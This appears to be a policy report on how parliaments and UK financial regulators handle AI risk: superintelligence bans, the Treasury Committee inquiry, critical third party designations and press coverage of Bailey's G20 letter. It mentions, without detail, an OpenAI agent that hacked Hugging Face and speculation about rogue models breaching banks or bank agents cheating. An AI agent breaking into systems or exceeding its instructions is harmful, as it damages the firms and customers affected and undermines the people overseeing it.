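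On 8 September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, that goes further than the statement. It would ban AI systems that could seriously damage national security by preventing the authorities from doing their jobs, punish offenders with fines or prison, and require the government to seek a global ban (Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). Sobel told the Commons that such a system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". He also said nobody knew how to keep one under control, a claim that is hard to test because nobody has built one.

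Bills from individual MPs rarely become law. The government said it would not support this one but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). More than ten MPs also backed an amendment, on which ControlAI advised, that would let ministers order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. The government rejected this kind of kill switch in September.

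### The European Parliament and Canada

The European Parliament has paid more attention to protecting individuals. On 26 November 2025 it voted 483 to 92 for a resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 to use social media and AI companions without parental consent. The text, led by the Danish social democrat Christel Schaldemose, cited research that a quarter of minors used smartphones in a problematic way, which is evidence about phones more than about AI. The resolution is not binding, because only the European Commission can propose most EU laws.

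The European Parliament's work on AI in finance has the same emphasis. The EU's AI Act, which the Parliament helped write, classes AI that judges people's creditworthiness as high-risk. This protects a borrower from an unfair refusal, whereas central bankers worry that many lenders' models might misjudge borrowers in the same way. In late 2025 the Parliament also adopted a report on AI in finance by Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative. The report mentioned dependence on a few technology suppliers, but it mainly called for clearer guidance on existing rules and warned against another layer of regulation.

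Canadian politicians describe AI in several competing ways. In 2025, speakers from the governing Liberals linked public investment in AI to well-paid jobs. The left-wing New Democrats wanted better unemployment insurance for workers replaced by AI. Liberal MPs including Judy Sgro and Jonathan Wilkinson have signed a Canadian ControlAI statement that describes superintelligence as a threat on the level of nuclear war and calls on Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" ban (AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*). ControlAI says its work also led to Canadian parliamentary hearings at which its staff testified.

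Similar statements in several parliaments may come from one organisation, so they are weaker evidence of independent concern than they first appear. For example, a German version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* promised to protect Germans but mistakenly said that "Canada should negotiate" the ban.

### What 1.5 million speeches contain

Individual quotations can't show what legislatures usually talk about. The largest systematic study, *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), covers only AI and work, in 33 national parliaments from January 2023 to April 2026. Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches and searched them for words about AI and automation in many languages, which left 19,411. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to identify 5,317 that connected AI to work.

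For each of these speeches, the model recorded whether the speaker described AI as a threat, an opportunity or both, and which response the speaker wanted. The model was not given the speaker's party family. A person coded 538 speeches separately and agreed with the model 97.8% of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work. A second person agreed 85.8% of the time on 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty.

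AI and work came up in only about one speech in 285, though the share rose over the period. When legislators proposed a response, 55.2% of the proposals were to support or invest in AI, 21.8% were to regulate or restrict it, 20.6% were for training, and 2.3% were to compensate workers. The parties differed more in how they described AI than in how often they mentioned it:

| Party family | Called AI a threat to work | Called AI an opportunity | Most common response |
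|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | about 90% | under 33% | Regulate or restrict |
| Green | More often than an opportunity | Less often than a threat | Even split between regulating and supporting |
| Social democratic | About as often as an opportunity | About as often as a threat | Support and invest |
| Liberal, conservative, Christian democratic, radical right | about 33% | 80–86% | Support and invest |

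The percentages can add up to more than 100 because one speech can include both descriptions. Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties were more optimistic than opposition parties, even after accounting for ideology and country. This matches the British exchange in May, when an opposition MP asked for the missing bill and a minister talked about productivity.

Radical-right parties mostly spoke about AI as an opportunity, which is surprising because earlier research had found that workers whose jobs machines might replace were more likely to vote for these parties. Even when speakers wanted regulation, the largest share of that discussion, 36.1%, was about copyright, creative work and the media. Only 13.0% was about software that manages workers or human oversight of it.

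The study ends in the month of the Mythos announcement, so it misses the debates that followed. It covers only full debates in lower houses, which leaves out US senators, the House of Lords, the European Parliament and committee hearings, the sources of many of the strongest warnings about superintelligence. It also doesn't measure how often legislators mention China, children or loss of control, except where they connect these to work.

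*Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025) describes a method that uses a language model to classify parliamentary sentences about AI by whether each contains a frame in Entman's sense. The method could cover every subject, but a single sentence often gives only part of a frame, such as the problem without the remedy.

### Why legislators and central bankers stress different risks

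Elections are the clearest reason. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in the American midterms said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. Sanders had told candidates in September that they had "got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

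Hickenlooper was unusually open about his electoral motive. In a letter of 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) told the two candidates for Senate leader that Democrats had "a two-year audition" before the presidential election. The letter mentions young people who cannot find a first job, families' energy bills, farmers' water, extreme inequality, terrorism and self-improving AI. It does not mention herding or leverage. An electoral motive gives him a reason to emphasise dangers that voters can picture, even if his worries are sincere.

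Voters also tell legislators about problems they experience directly, such as their electricity bills, but rarely about correlated trading models. In late September, the only AI measure Congress seemed likely to pass before the election was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

Committees also influence which risks legislators emphasise. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a framework in October that gave the federal government a role in testing AI (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). Testing fits her committee's remit because it oversees the department that sets technical standards. The Commons science committee warned in July that Britain might be unable to rely "even on its allies" for technology, according to the Oxford Martin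 School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* (2026). Specialist committees such as the Treasury Committee handle most work on financial stability, so many legislators never have to think about it.

Hearings may sharpen party differences. *C-QUERI* (2025) collects questions from congressional hearings on all subjects and tests whether software can predict a questioner's party from the wording alone. The software usually did better in general and oversight hearings than in hearings on technical legislation, but it failed in oversight hearings when control of the government was split between parties. The overall pattern fits the idea that politicians use the most visible hearings to send party messages.

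Legislators depend more on outside help than central bankers do, because an MP has a few staff while a central bank has hundreds of economists. The MP who opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI, a campaign group, for help in preparing it (Hansard (2025)). An MP who accepts a complete draft bill from ControlAI saves months of work, but the group then decides much of what the bill covers. The AI industry also spends money to influence politicians. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, began in 2025 with more than $100m to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic later gave $20m to a group that supports stronger rules.

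### Does calling AI a security threat win support for rules?

Politicians from opposing parties seem to find it easier to work together when they describe AI as a security threat. The bills by Hawley and Blumenthal, Obernolte and Trahan, and Lieu and Moran all have sponsors from both parties, and ControlAI's statement has supporters across British politics. Sanders attended a conference on AI alongside Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser. By contrast, the study of speeches found a wide gap between left and right on the subject of work.

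Des Browne, the former British defence secretary, argued in a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, that the same could be true between countries. No state would benefit if anyone built a technology that nobody could control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban (Browne (2026)). His argument is strongest if governments believe superintelligence would be uncontrollable. A government that expects to control it and gain a decisive advantage over its rivals has a reason to keep building. Politicians who treat China as the main threat often reason this way, so security can also be an argument for fewer rules.

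Berger wants Parliament to recognise superintelligence as a threat, but she also wants large investments in British AI so that the country depends less on America and China. These aims are compatible if Britain builds only limited systems, but a country worried about dependence will find it hard to stop while others continue.

Legislators who agree on the danger have also not agreed on a law. Congress has shown more willingness to regulate, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, expected the process to be slow. After Axios reported on internal safety alarms at AI companies in November, the politicians quoted demanding restrictions in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) were all top Democrats. *Why They Disagree* (2025) looked at public arguments about AI more generally and found that existential risk was the most polarised of the subjects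 it examined. Security concerns may unite the politicians who already worry about AI but persuade few others.

Critics also object that talk of extinction takes attention away from harms that are already happening. A related idea in political science is securitisation, which Ole Wæver and others developed in the 1990s. If a politician convinces people that something threatens their survival, they will accept exceptional measures, and questions about cost or fairness become harder to ask.

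The FRONTIER Act shows what a security law can leave out. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1bn in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed dangers, such as help with biological or cyber weapons (Representative Trahan's office (2026), *The FRONTIER Act*). An AI-enabled attack that cost banks over $1bn might qualify, but harm to a thousand teenagers in separate chatbot conversations would not, nor would a slow loss of office jobs.

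A narrow definition is sensible in a law about catastrophes, because inspectors who had to look for every kind of harm would probably miss the worst ones. Other laws can address harms to teenagers. The critics' worry is more serious if Congress passes only a security law, or combines it with a ban on state consumer protection laws. So far there is little sign that security has crowded out other subjects, since the Take It Down Act became law while the catastrophe bills were still waiting for a vote.

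Secrecy could become a bigger problem. Hickok and Rotenberg, who run a centre for AI policy, criticised Senator Chuck Schumer for conducting much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors in 2023, and they want the next leader to hold public hearings. Some details of how a model breaks into networks should stay private, because attackers could use them. But if legislators hear most of the evidence in closed briefings, voters cannot judge whether the danger justifies the law, and companies in the room have a better chance of influencing the law than critics outside.

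## What happened when British MPs accused the Bank of England of waiting to see?

The House of Commons Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into AI in financial services in February 2025. It received 84 written submissions, held four oral sessions and published its report on 20 January 2026. The MPs concluded that the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury were taking a "wait and see" approach that could seriously harm consumers and the financial system, but all three rejected the label.

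### What the MPs heard

The label echoes a question that Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, put to officials on 15 October 2025. According to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), she asked whether they knew what they were looking for, then added, "Or are you waiting for something to go wrong before you act?"

David Geale of the FCA answered that his supervisors were not coders and would not examine individual models. The supervisors expected firms to show that customers were getting the right results, and could look at complaints and sales for signs of trouble. He admitted that the FCA would probably not spot a rogue piece of data in a model. Tom Mutton of the Bank said that supervisors could not check every position in a bank's trading book either, so they checked how the bank controlled its risks.

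This is a reasonable way to supervise thousands of firms, but it often means finding a problem only after it has hurt someone. A customer wrongly refused a loan because of a faulty model can complain and get compensation, but that process can't reverse a market crash.

Most of the claims about financial stability came from the officials themselves. Mutton listed cyberattacks, outages and herding, and said only 34% of managers felt they fully understood the models their firms used. Jonathan Hall of the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) warned that trading models could be dangerous even if they worked very well, because the most successful kind would take over the market and leave it brittle.

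The MP Bobby Dean cited a figure that 90% of British banks relied on AI from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Hall said the top three cloud suppliers had almost 75% of the cloud business in the Bank and FCA's survey. The two numbers measure different things, but both suggest heavy dependence on a few companies. Mutton thought it was hard to separate an AI model from the cloud service and data that came with it, which would matter when the Treasury chose which suppliers to bring under oversight.

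The MPs pressed harder on the risks to consumers. John Glen said the committee had received evidence that AI could infer customers' characteristics, which might let firms exclude people who were unlikely to be profitable. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, replied that more data could also help people whom lenders had turned away because of their postcode. Geale said FCA research on insurance had found no evidence of systemic bias, but accepted that some communities could be at risk of exclusion as data improved. He called that a question of social policy, since the FCA could not force insurers to insure anyone. In its report, the committee also warned of credit and insurance decisions that customers could not understand, misleading financial advice from chatbots, and fraud.

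John Grady asked whether the Bank had done any contingency planning for a crash driven by AI. Hall said the Bank had run a stress test of the whole financial system, but not with an AI scenario, and that it could do so in future.

### What the report demanded

The report made three main recommendations. The Bank and the FCA should run AI-specific stress tests so that firms are ready for market shocks caused by AI. The FCA should publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers are accountable for when it causes harm. The Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the same date.

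Little of this was new. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, had discussed AI stress tests in a 2024 speech, and the law on critical third parties already existed. The MPs wanted the authorities to do what officials had so far only said they could do.

The MPs also disagreed with the FCA about whether its rules were sufficient. Rusu had said the existing regime had "enough regulatory bite that we don't need to write new rules for AI", as quoted in City AM's *UK financial system exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks*. Hillier wrote in the same newspaper that she did not feel confident the financial system was prepared for a major AI-related incident.

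### How Britain oversees critical suppliers

The FPC concluded in 2021 that firms' dependence on shared technology suppliers was a material risk to financial stability and asked for new powers. Parliament granted them in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023.

When deciding whether to designate a supplier, the Treasury considers how important its services are and how many financial firms use them. HM Treasury (2024) said it expected to designate only a small number of suppliers. It would generally act on a recommendation from the regulators, though it can act without one.

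The Bank, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the FCA then oversee the supplier together. They can demand information, assess how well it would cope with disruption, and make and enforce rules for it. The rules require suppliers to test their plans for serious disruption and report major incidents. Regulators can publicly censure a supplier that breaks the rules or restrict its dealings with financial firms, but they cannot fine it. The power to restrict is hard to use against a large cloud company, because cutting banks off from it could cause the disruption the regime is meant to prevent.

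The rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but apply only to designated suppliers, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* explains. When the MPs reported a year later, the Treasury had still not designated any. Hillier had already written to the Treasury minister Lucy Rigby on 20 October 2025, the day of the Amazon outage, to ask why Amazon had not been designated. The Treasury Committee's *AI in financial services* (2025) page lists three more letters between them by mid-November.

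### The replies

The committee published the authorities' replies on 16 April 2026. Breeden wrote that the Bank had "invested heavily" in analysing the risks and would "not hesitate to act when justified". She agreed that stress tests were valuable, and said the Bank was analysing AI scenarios and working to include them in its cyber and operational tests. She said the FPC would monitor how the regime for suppliers was implemented. The MPs had suggested that the FPC use its power to make a formal recommendation to the Treasury if progress was slow, but she did not say whether it would.

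The Treasury replied that existing rules already required firms to manage risks from technology, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. It was gathering evidence on suppliers and expected to make its first decisions that year. The FCA pointed to its work with firms and to the Mills Review, which was looking at how AI would affect retail finance into the 2030s. *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (Wiles, 2026) reported that the FCA also emphasised that AI was already within its remit.

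According to Bruce, Hillier said the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" but that she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury". Rigby would not say which suppliers the Treasury was considering.

### Was "wait and see" fair?

The table sorts the main measures in the replies by whether they were binding on firms in April 2026 and whether they tested what happens when AI fails.

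| Measure | What it does | Binding on firms? | Tests an AI failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI survey, roundtables and AI Consortium | Gathers information and views | No | No |
| Model risk principles (2023) | Tell banks how supervisors expect them to control models of all kinds | Expectations, not rules | No, banks check their own models |
| PRA priorities for 2026 | Put AI on the agenda for meetings with firms | No new requirement | No |
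| Consumer Duty and senior managers regime | Require good outcomes for customers and make named managers accountable | Yes | No |
| FCA sandbox and live testing | Let volunteer firms try out AI products | No | Partly, one product at a time |
| Two cyber scenarios from an industry taskforce | Give firms material for their own exercises | No | Yes, if firms use them |
| Analysis of AI investment and adoption | Explores effects on markets and the economy | No | Market shocks only |
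| Simulated trading agents | Research into herding | No | Yes, in an artificial market |
| AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests | Would test firms against AI-related disruption | Still in preparation | Not yet |
| Critical third party rules | Oversee important suppliers | Nobody designated | Not yet |

The MPs had the better case on whether the authorities had prepared for an AI failure. Most of the list was monitoring, discussion or research. The binding rules were general and did not mention AI, and the work closest to a stress test of firms was unfinished. The accusation of waiting to see was unfair, though, if it meant that officials were ignoring AI.

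Breeden also gave some evidence that did not address the MPs' question. She cited a consultation in which many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to safe adoption of AI in the UK. That suggests the rules did not stop firms from using AI, but it is little evidence of whether they would protect customers or markets. She also noted that the industry had welcomed the PRA's approach. Firms are well placed to judge whether a rule is workable, but they have an interest in keeping rules light.

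The officials' best argument was that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. Hall had told the MPs that under outcome-based rules, firms know what regulators expect whatever technology they adopt, and Geale thought prescriptive rules would miss things. This is a good reason not to write a rulebook for credit-scoring models that could be out of date within a year. It is a much weaker reason to delay stress tests, which would help officials find out whether new rules were needed, and no reason to delay designating a cloud company that most banks had depended on for years.

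### The June letters and the July hearing

The focus of the dispute changed because of Claude Mythos. On 25 June 2026 the committee wrote to the Bank, the FCA and the National Cyber Security Centre about frontier AI, asking, among other things, who was in charge of the response for financial services.

In *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Bailey (2026) replied on 9 July that cyber resilience was "inherently a shared responsibility" between regulators, government and national security authorities. He added in a footnote that the Treasury was the lead government department for the sector's resilience. This probably describes the system accurately, but MPs can't tell from it who would make the final decision if several banks failed at once.

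The rest of the letter mainly explained why AI-enabled cyberattacks could become systemic. But Bailey also went further than Breeden had in April. In May the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury had told firms what to do about frontier AI within the existing framework. He wrote that the Bank was now considering whether the current standard of recovery was still adequate. It might expect some important services to have a "stand-in facility" to provide a minimum level of service while the main system was down. This change was probably a response to Mythos more than to the committee.

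Bailey appeared before the committee five days later. He had accepted at an earlier hearing that fewer Bank staff now worked on climate change, so Jim Dickson asked whether the Bank still had strong teams working on it. "We have to allocate our resources to reflect the relative risks," Bailey answered. "For instance, AI has come up the league table very rapidly." The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records the exchange.

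Moving staff takes more effort than giving a speech, so the move is useful evidence that the Bank had changed its priorities as well as its language. But Bailey didn't say how many people had moved, or whether they worked on cyberattacks, markets or something else. He also stressed that he was ranking climate risk against other risks and was not saying that it had fallen.

Dean told Bailey that critics would say "I told you so", and asked what the Bank had failed to foresee. Bailey said the AI companies had been surprised too. He had spoken to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about how far Mythos had advanced. Dean accepted that progress had been faster than expected, but reminded Bailey that regulators had told the inquiry their existing frameworks were fine, and asked whether he still thought so. Bailey did not say directly whether he had changed his mind. He called the committee's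 report "very helpful and very good" on banks' own use of AI, and said that subject should be kept separate from frontier AI and cyberattacks.

The critics were only partly vindicated. The MPs' report named cyberattacks among the risks, but the FPC had done so nine months earlier, and neither predicted a model like Mythos. Bailey considered trading by AI agents, another of the MPs' concerns, "still more talk than actuality".

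Bailey was less certain about the law. Grady asked who would be responsible if a bank's AI agent cheated. Bailey said that a human agent who exceeds their instructions can be liable for what they do, but an AI agent is not a legal person. He thought the bank would therefore be responsible for everything its agent did, though he stressed that he was not a lawyer and that the question had hardly been tested. Grady asked for a written answer, and Bailey sent one three days later, according to the Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from the Governor of the Bank of England to the Chair* (2026).

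If Bailey's understanding is right, banks have a strong reason to be careful with agents. But a bank can be liable for far more than it can pay, and liability doesn't prevent several banks' agents from making the same mistake at the same time.

Dean also asked whether the Bank had enough staff and knowledge to oversee technology companies with opaque systems. Nathanaël Benjamin, the Bank's director for financial stability strategy and risk, said the PRA had "entire divisions" of specialists in operational resilience. He was not worried about getting information from the four companies the Treasury had just designated. Oversight of those companies had begun only the day before, so there was no record yet to support his confidence.

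### Whom did the Treasury designate?

In his letter of 9 July, Bailey said he expected the first designations within days. The Treasury announced them the next day, and they took effect on 13 July. On 17 November, the Treasury added five more suppliers, bringing the total to nine. The list below combines the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* with Wraight's (2026) *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

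| Supplier | Announced | Main service to financial firms |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 10 July 2026 | Cloud computing |
| Google Cloud | 10 July 2026 | Cloud computing |
| Microsoft | 10 July 2026 | Cloud computing |
| Oracle | 10 July 2026 | Cloud computing and databases |
| BlackRock | 17 November 2026 | Aladdin, a system for managing investments |
| Bloomberg | 17 November 2026 | Market data and trading tools |
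| Bottomline | 17 November 2026 | Payments software |
| Broadridge | 17 November 2026 | Processing of trades |
| Form3 | 17 November 2026 | Payments processing |

The Treasury had therefore dealt with the major cloud providers well before the MPs' deadline, but it had not designated any company that mainly develops AI, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

The cloud designations may cover some AI, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to AI models. But oversight applies only to services whose failure could threaten the financial system, and the July announcement did not list those services. If a bank uses an Anthropic model that runs in Amazon's data centres and the data centres fail, the regulators can ask Amazon what went wrong and require changes. They have no such power over Anthropic if it releases a faulty version of the model.

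The regime also concerns failure and disruption, so it fits an outage better than a model that keeps running but gives many firms the same bad answer. For example, regulators can now check whether BlackRock's Aladdin would survive a cyberattack, but it's less clear that they could object if investors who relied on its analysis all decided to sell at the same time.

There is a legal argument for leaving out the AI developers. The Treasury can add a supplier only if it believes the supplier's failure could threaten stability or confidence, and in April the Bank had found that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that posed systemic risk. That argument weakened in October, when the Bank and FCA's survey showed that outside companies provided more than half of the AI systems firms considered most important. The law sets no limit on the number of suppliers, so the Treasury can add more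 at any time.

### Did the guidance and the stress tests appear?

The FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a paper on good and poor practice, on 19 October, more than two months before the MPs' deadline, and updated it on 1 December. Its examples come from supervision, talks with firms and the FCA's testing programmes. The law firm Latham & Watkins described it as guidance to help firms apply the existing rules, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026) reported that the paper also warned about firms relying too much on AI providers.

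The accountability half of the recommendation was less clearly fulfilled. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in November that the paper shed little light on what the FCA expects, and that AI exposed a gap in senior managers' accountability (Rundle, 2026). Lawyers who advise managers naturally want clear rules, but the MPs had asked for them too. Examples of what good firms do don't tell a manager how much checking would be enough to avoid punishment after an AI system harms customers.

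On 24 November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) also set out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that offer AI agents for financial services. The regulatory status of general chatbots was still in dispute. In September, peers had pressed the FCA on whether it should regulate platforms such as ChatGPT, according to *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT* (Hughes, 2026). The Treasury Committee had warned about misleading advice from chatbots eight months earlier.

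There has been less progress on stress tests. The MPs' recommendation was about readiness for market shocks that AI itself causes, such as herding by trading agents. The Bank's exercise on a collapse in AI share prices, which Bailey mentioned at the July hearing, instead tested the effects of investors losing faith in AI companies. The Bank's herding simulations with other central banks were still research. In his letter, Bailey said the Bank was still working to add AI scenarios to its cyber stress tests, much as Breeden had said in April. By early December, neither the Bank nor the FCA appeared to have published results from a test of how firms would cope with an AI failure.

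### What did the MPs add?

The inquiry produced little new evidence about systemic risk. The FPC had already described the main risks, and the most useful statistics came from the Bank and FCA's own survey.

The MPs' report covered both consumers and financial stability, which is difficult for the Bank's Financial Policy Committee because its remit is narrower. Covering them together is useful because the same opaque model may harm both.

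The hearings also led officials to admit publicly things that their reports had not stressed. Hall said the Bank had not yet tested an AI-driven crash, Geale said the FCA would probably miss bad data in a model, and Bailey said the law on AI agents was largely untested. A central bank might eventually have published all of this, but probably in vaguer language.

The MPs' influence on the Treasury is the hardest to judge. Breeden's letter shows that officials were already preparing designations in December 2025, before the report came out. The Amazon outage and Mythos gave ministers further reasons to hurry. But while the Bank had mostly reported patiently on the Treasury's progress, Hillier demanded to know why the Treasury was taking so long, and ministers publicly committed to making decisions in 2026. The committee may have brought those decisions forward by a few months, though nothing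 in the public record proves it.

The report's two recommendations with deadlines have made the most progress. The third, a demand for stress tests, had no deadline, but setting one might not have made much difference. Stress tests are the hardest of the three to carry out, because officials would first have to decide what an AI failure looks like.

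## Do official warnings change what the public believes?

It is hard to tell whether official warnings about AI have changed what the public thinks. Officials write most of them for banks and other officials, and everyone else usually sees only journalists' accounts of them. It was much easier for Meg Hillier to check what came of her committee's report, because she only had to see whether the Treasury had designated a supplier.

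### Four different effects

A warning can get people's attention, change how dangerous they think AI is, change how much they trust the official who gave it, or make them want stricter rules. Showing each effect takes different evidence.

| Effect | What has to change | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | More people have heard the warning | Surveys that ask what people heard and where |
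| Belief about the risk | People think harm is likelier or worse | Experiments that compare readers with non-readers |
| Trust in the speaker | People rely more or less on that official's word about AI | The same trust question before and after the warning |
| Support for rules | People favour a particular rule and accept its cost | Questions that name the rule, or petitions and votes |

These effects can occur separately. Someone might hear a warning from the Bank of England, believe it, and conclude that the Bank has lost control. Someone else might want strict rules because of what chatbots do to teenagers, without ever having heard of the Financial Policy Committee. Strong public support for regulation is therefore not evidence that people listened to central bankers.

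Trust is especially easy to measure wrongly. In its regular public survey, the Bank of England asks people how satisfied they are with the way it sets interest rates to control inflation. Their answers depend heavily on prices in the shops, so they are a poor measure of whether people believe Andrew Bailey's warnings about cyberattacks.

### What the press made of one letter

In a two-page letter to the G20 dated 28 August 2026, Bailey wrote that frontier AI's "potential impact" on cyber risk was the "most immediate concern" for the financial system, as quoted in Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*. He added that the technology "may have the ability materially to alter" how fast, how widely and how cheaply attackers work. Bailey limited his claim to the financial system, ranked the risk by how soon it could matter, and described the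 impact as potential.

Bailey's newer worry was borrowing in the stock market, including by leveraged funds and ordinary investors who all buy whatever has been rising. He wrote that this borrowing was interacting with high prices and with AI companies' investments in one another, so a large shock or a combination of shocks could trigger several weaknesses at once.

Headline writers mostly changed how the risk was ranked. Reuters' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026) replaced "most immediate" with "top". The Next Web's *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* (2026) went a little further, and Investment Executive's *FSB warns of frontier AI threat* called powerful AI the most urgent threat to financial markets. Bailey had not written that cyberattacks were the biggest danger, and a less immediate risk could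 do more damage.

The boldest headline in the specialist press was Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*. Bailey had said that an attack could undermine confidence and that leverage could make a market fall worse. The headline merged these two points into a claim that AI could cause a crash, though the subheading mentioned both cyber security and leveraged investment.

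Other outlets treated the letter as a story about share prices. Manx Radio carried a Sky News report that began with AI causing a worldwide downturn and mentioned cyber security only when describing the Bank's July report. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's headline for *İngiltere Merkez Bankası Başkanı'ndan G20'ye uyarı* was that AI could trigger a global economic crisis. The Workers Revolutionary Party, a small far-left British party, wrote in its editorial *Bank of England boss warns of global economic collapse* (2026) that the investment boom was "on the brink of coming apart". Bailey had written only that markets "remain vulnerable" to a disorderly fall.

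The articles were often more careful than their headlines. The table also includes Seers's Reuters report, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (Vasques, 2026), Gizmodo's *Bank of England Governor Warns AI Represents Threat to the Global Economy*, and a law firm's summary (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

| Outlet | "May" alter cyber risk | Passage on leverage |
|---|---|---|
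| Seers | Became "could" | In the last paragraph |
| The Next Web | Became "can" | Brief mention |
| Investment Executive | Kept | Near the end |
| The Record | Left out | Left out |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Quoted | Left out |
| Vasques | Quoted | Left out |
| Gizmodo | Became "can" | Quoted at length |
| Regulation Tomorrow | Became "could", and "materially" became "fundamentally" | Fullest account |
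| Manx Radio | Left out | Main subject |
| Workers Revolutionary Party | Quoted, after predicting a crash | Main subject |

Most of these outlets kept "may" or "could" somewhere, so they preserved the letter's conditions better than the headlines suggest. But few readers would have learned that Bailey feared several weaknesses might cause trouble at the same time. Someone who read only The Record would think the letter was about hackers, while a Manx Radio listener would think it was about a stock market bubble.

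The Financial Stability Board (FSB) contributed to this by presenting the same letter in two different ways. The press release listed frontier AI first and leverage last, and it referred to "the risks posed by" the models without the word "may". The web page (Financial Stability Board, 2026) listed the danger of a market correction first and kept the "may". A journalist in a hurry could reasonably have taken either AI or a market correction as the main point.

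The Next Web made two mistakes that were harder to excuse. It reported that Bailey's letter cited the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, but Fitzgerald, in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, wrote that Bailey did not directly address the incident. Seers had mentioned it as background, and The Next Web, which relied on the Reuters report, probably mistook the background for part of the letter. The Next Web also said the IMF and the FSB had reached the same ranking independently, although the IMF takes part in the FSB's work.

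The letter even ended up in a database of AI incidents and hazards run by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The OECD's entry, *Bank of England Governor Warns of AI-Driven Financial System Risks* (2026), is based on press coverage and has an AI-written summary. Anyone who counts entries to see whether AI is becoming more dangerous could therefore count a warning as evidence of the danger.

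A dozen articles are too few to show how the press usually treats such letters. They also can't show what readers took away, since many people skim the headline and forget it.

### A correction in the Daily Mail

A month earlier, Bailey himself had tried to correct a Daily Mail article about the Hugging Face incident. According to Investment International, Connor Axiotes, a policy analyst at the British Conservation Alliance, claimed in the article that the Bank of England had less sophisticated cyber security than Hugging Face and that a rogue or malicious model could easily get into every high street bank.

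In his reply of 23 July, Bailey called the claim about the Bank's defences "totally wrong, unfounded and dangerous". But he agreed that frontier AI was a serious matter and told readers to worry about the wider risk to banks and their customers, including more disruptive outages and more convincing scams.

In one short letter, Bailey tried to raise concern about AI and lower concern about the Bank. This is difficult because a reader may wonder why the Bank should be safe from something that threatens everyone else. Bailey could not prove that it was safe, since describing its defences would help attackers. He had to ask readers to take his word for it, which works best on people who already trust the Bank.

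Bailey also did not directly deny the claim about high street banks. He wrote that the Bank uses stress tests and penetration tests, in which hired hackers try to break in, to make these banks prove they can detect attacks and recover. He did not say how the banks had performed.

Research on corrections is fairly encouraging. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people. People generally moved towards the facts, even when these did not suit their politics. But Bailey's reply, unlike those corrections, mostly gave readers an assurance rather than a fact. It also spread the accusation to people who had never seen the original article, such as readers of Investment International.

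### What experiments on AI messages found

Experiments can show whether a message changes beliefs, because researchers decide at random who reads it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used this method in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now, a familiar objection in the debate over parliamentary campaigns on superintelligence.

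Three online experiments in 2024 had 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, on one of three subjects: AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across subjects.

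Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they tested many hypotheses.

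| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
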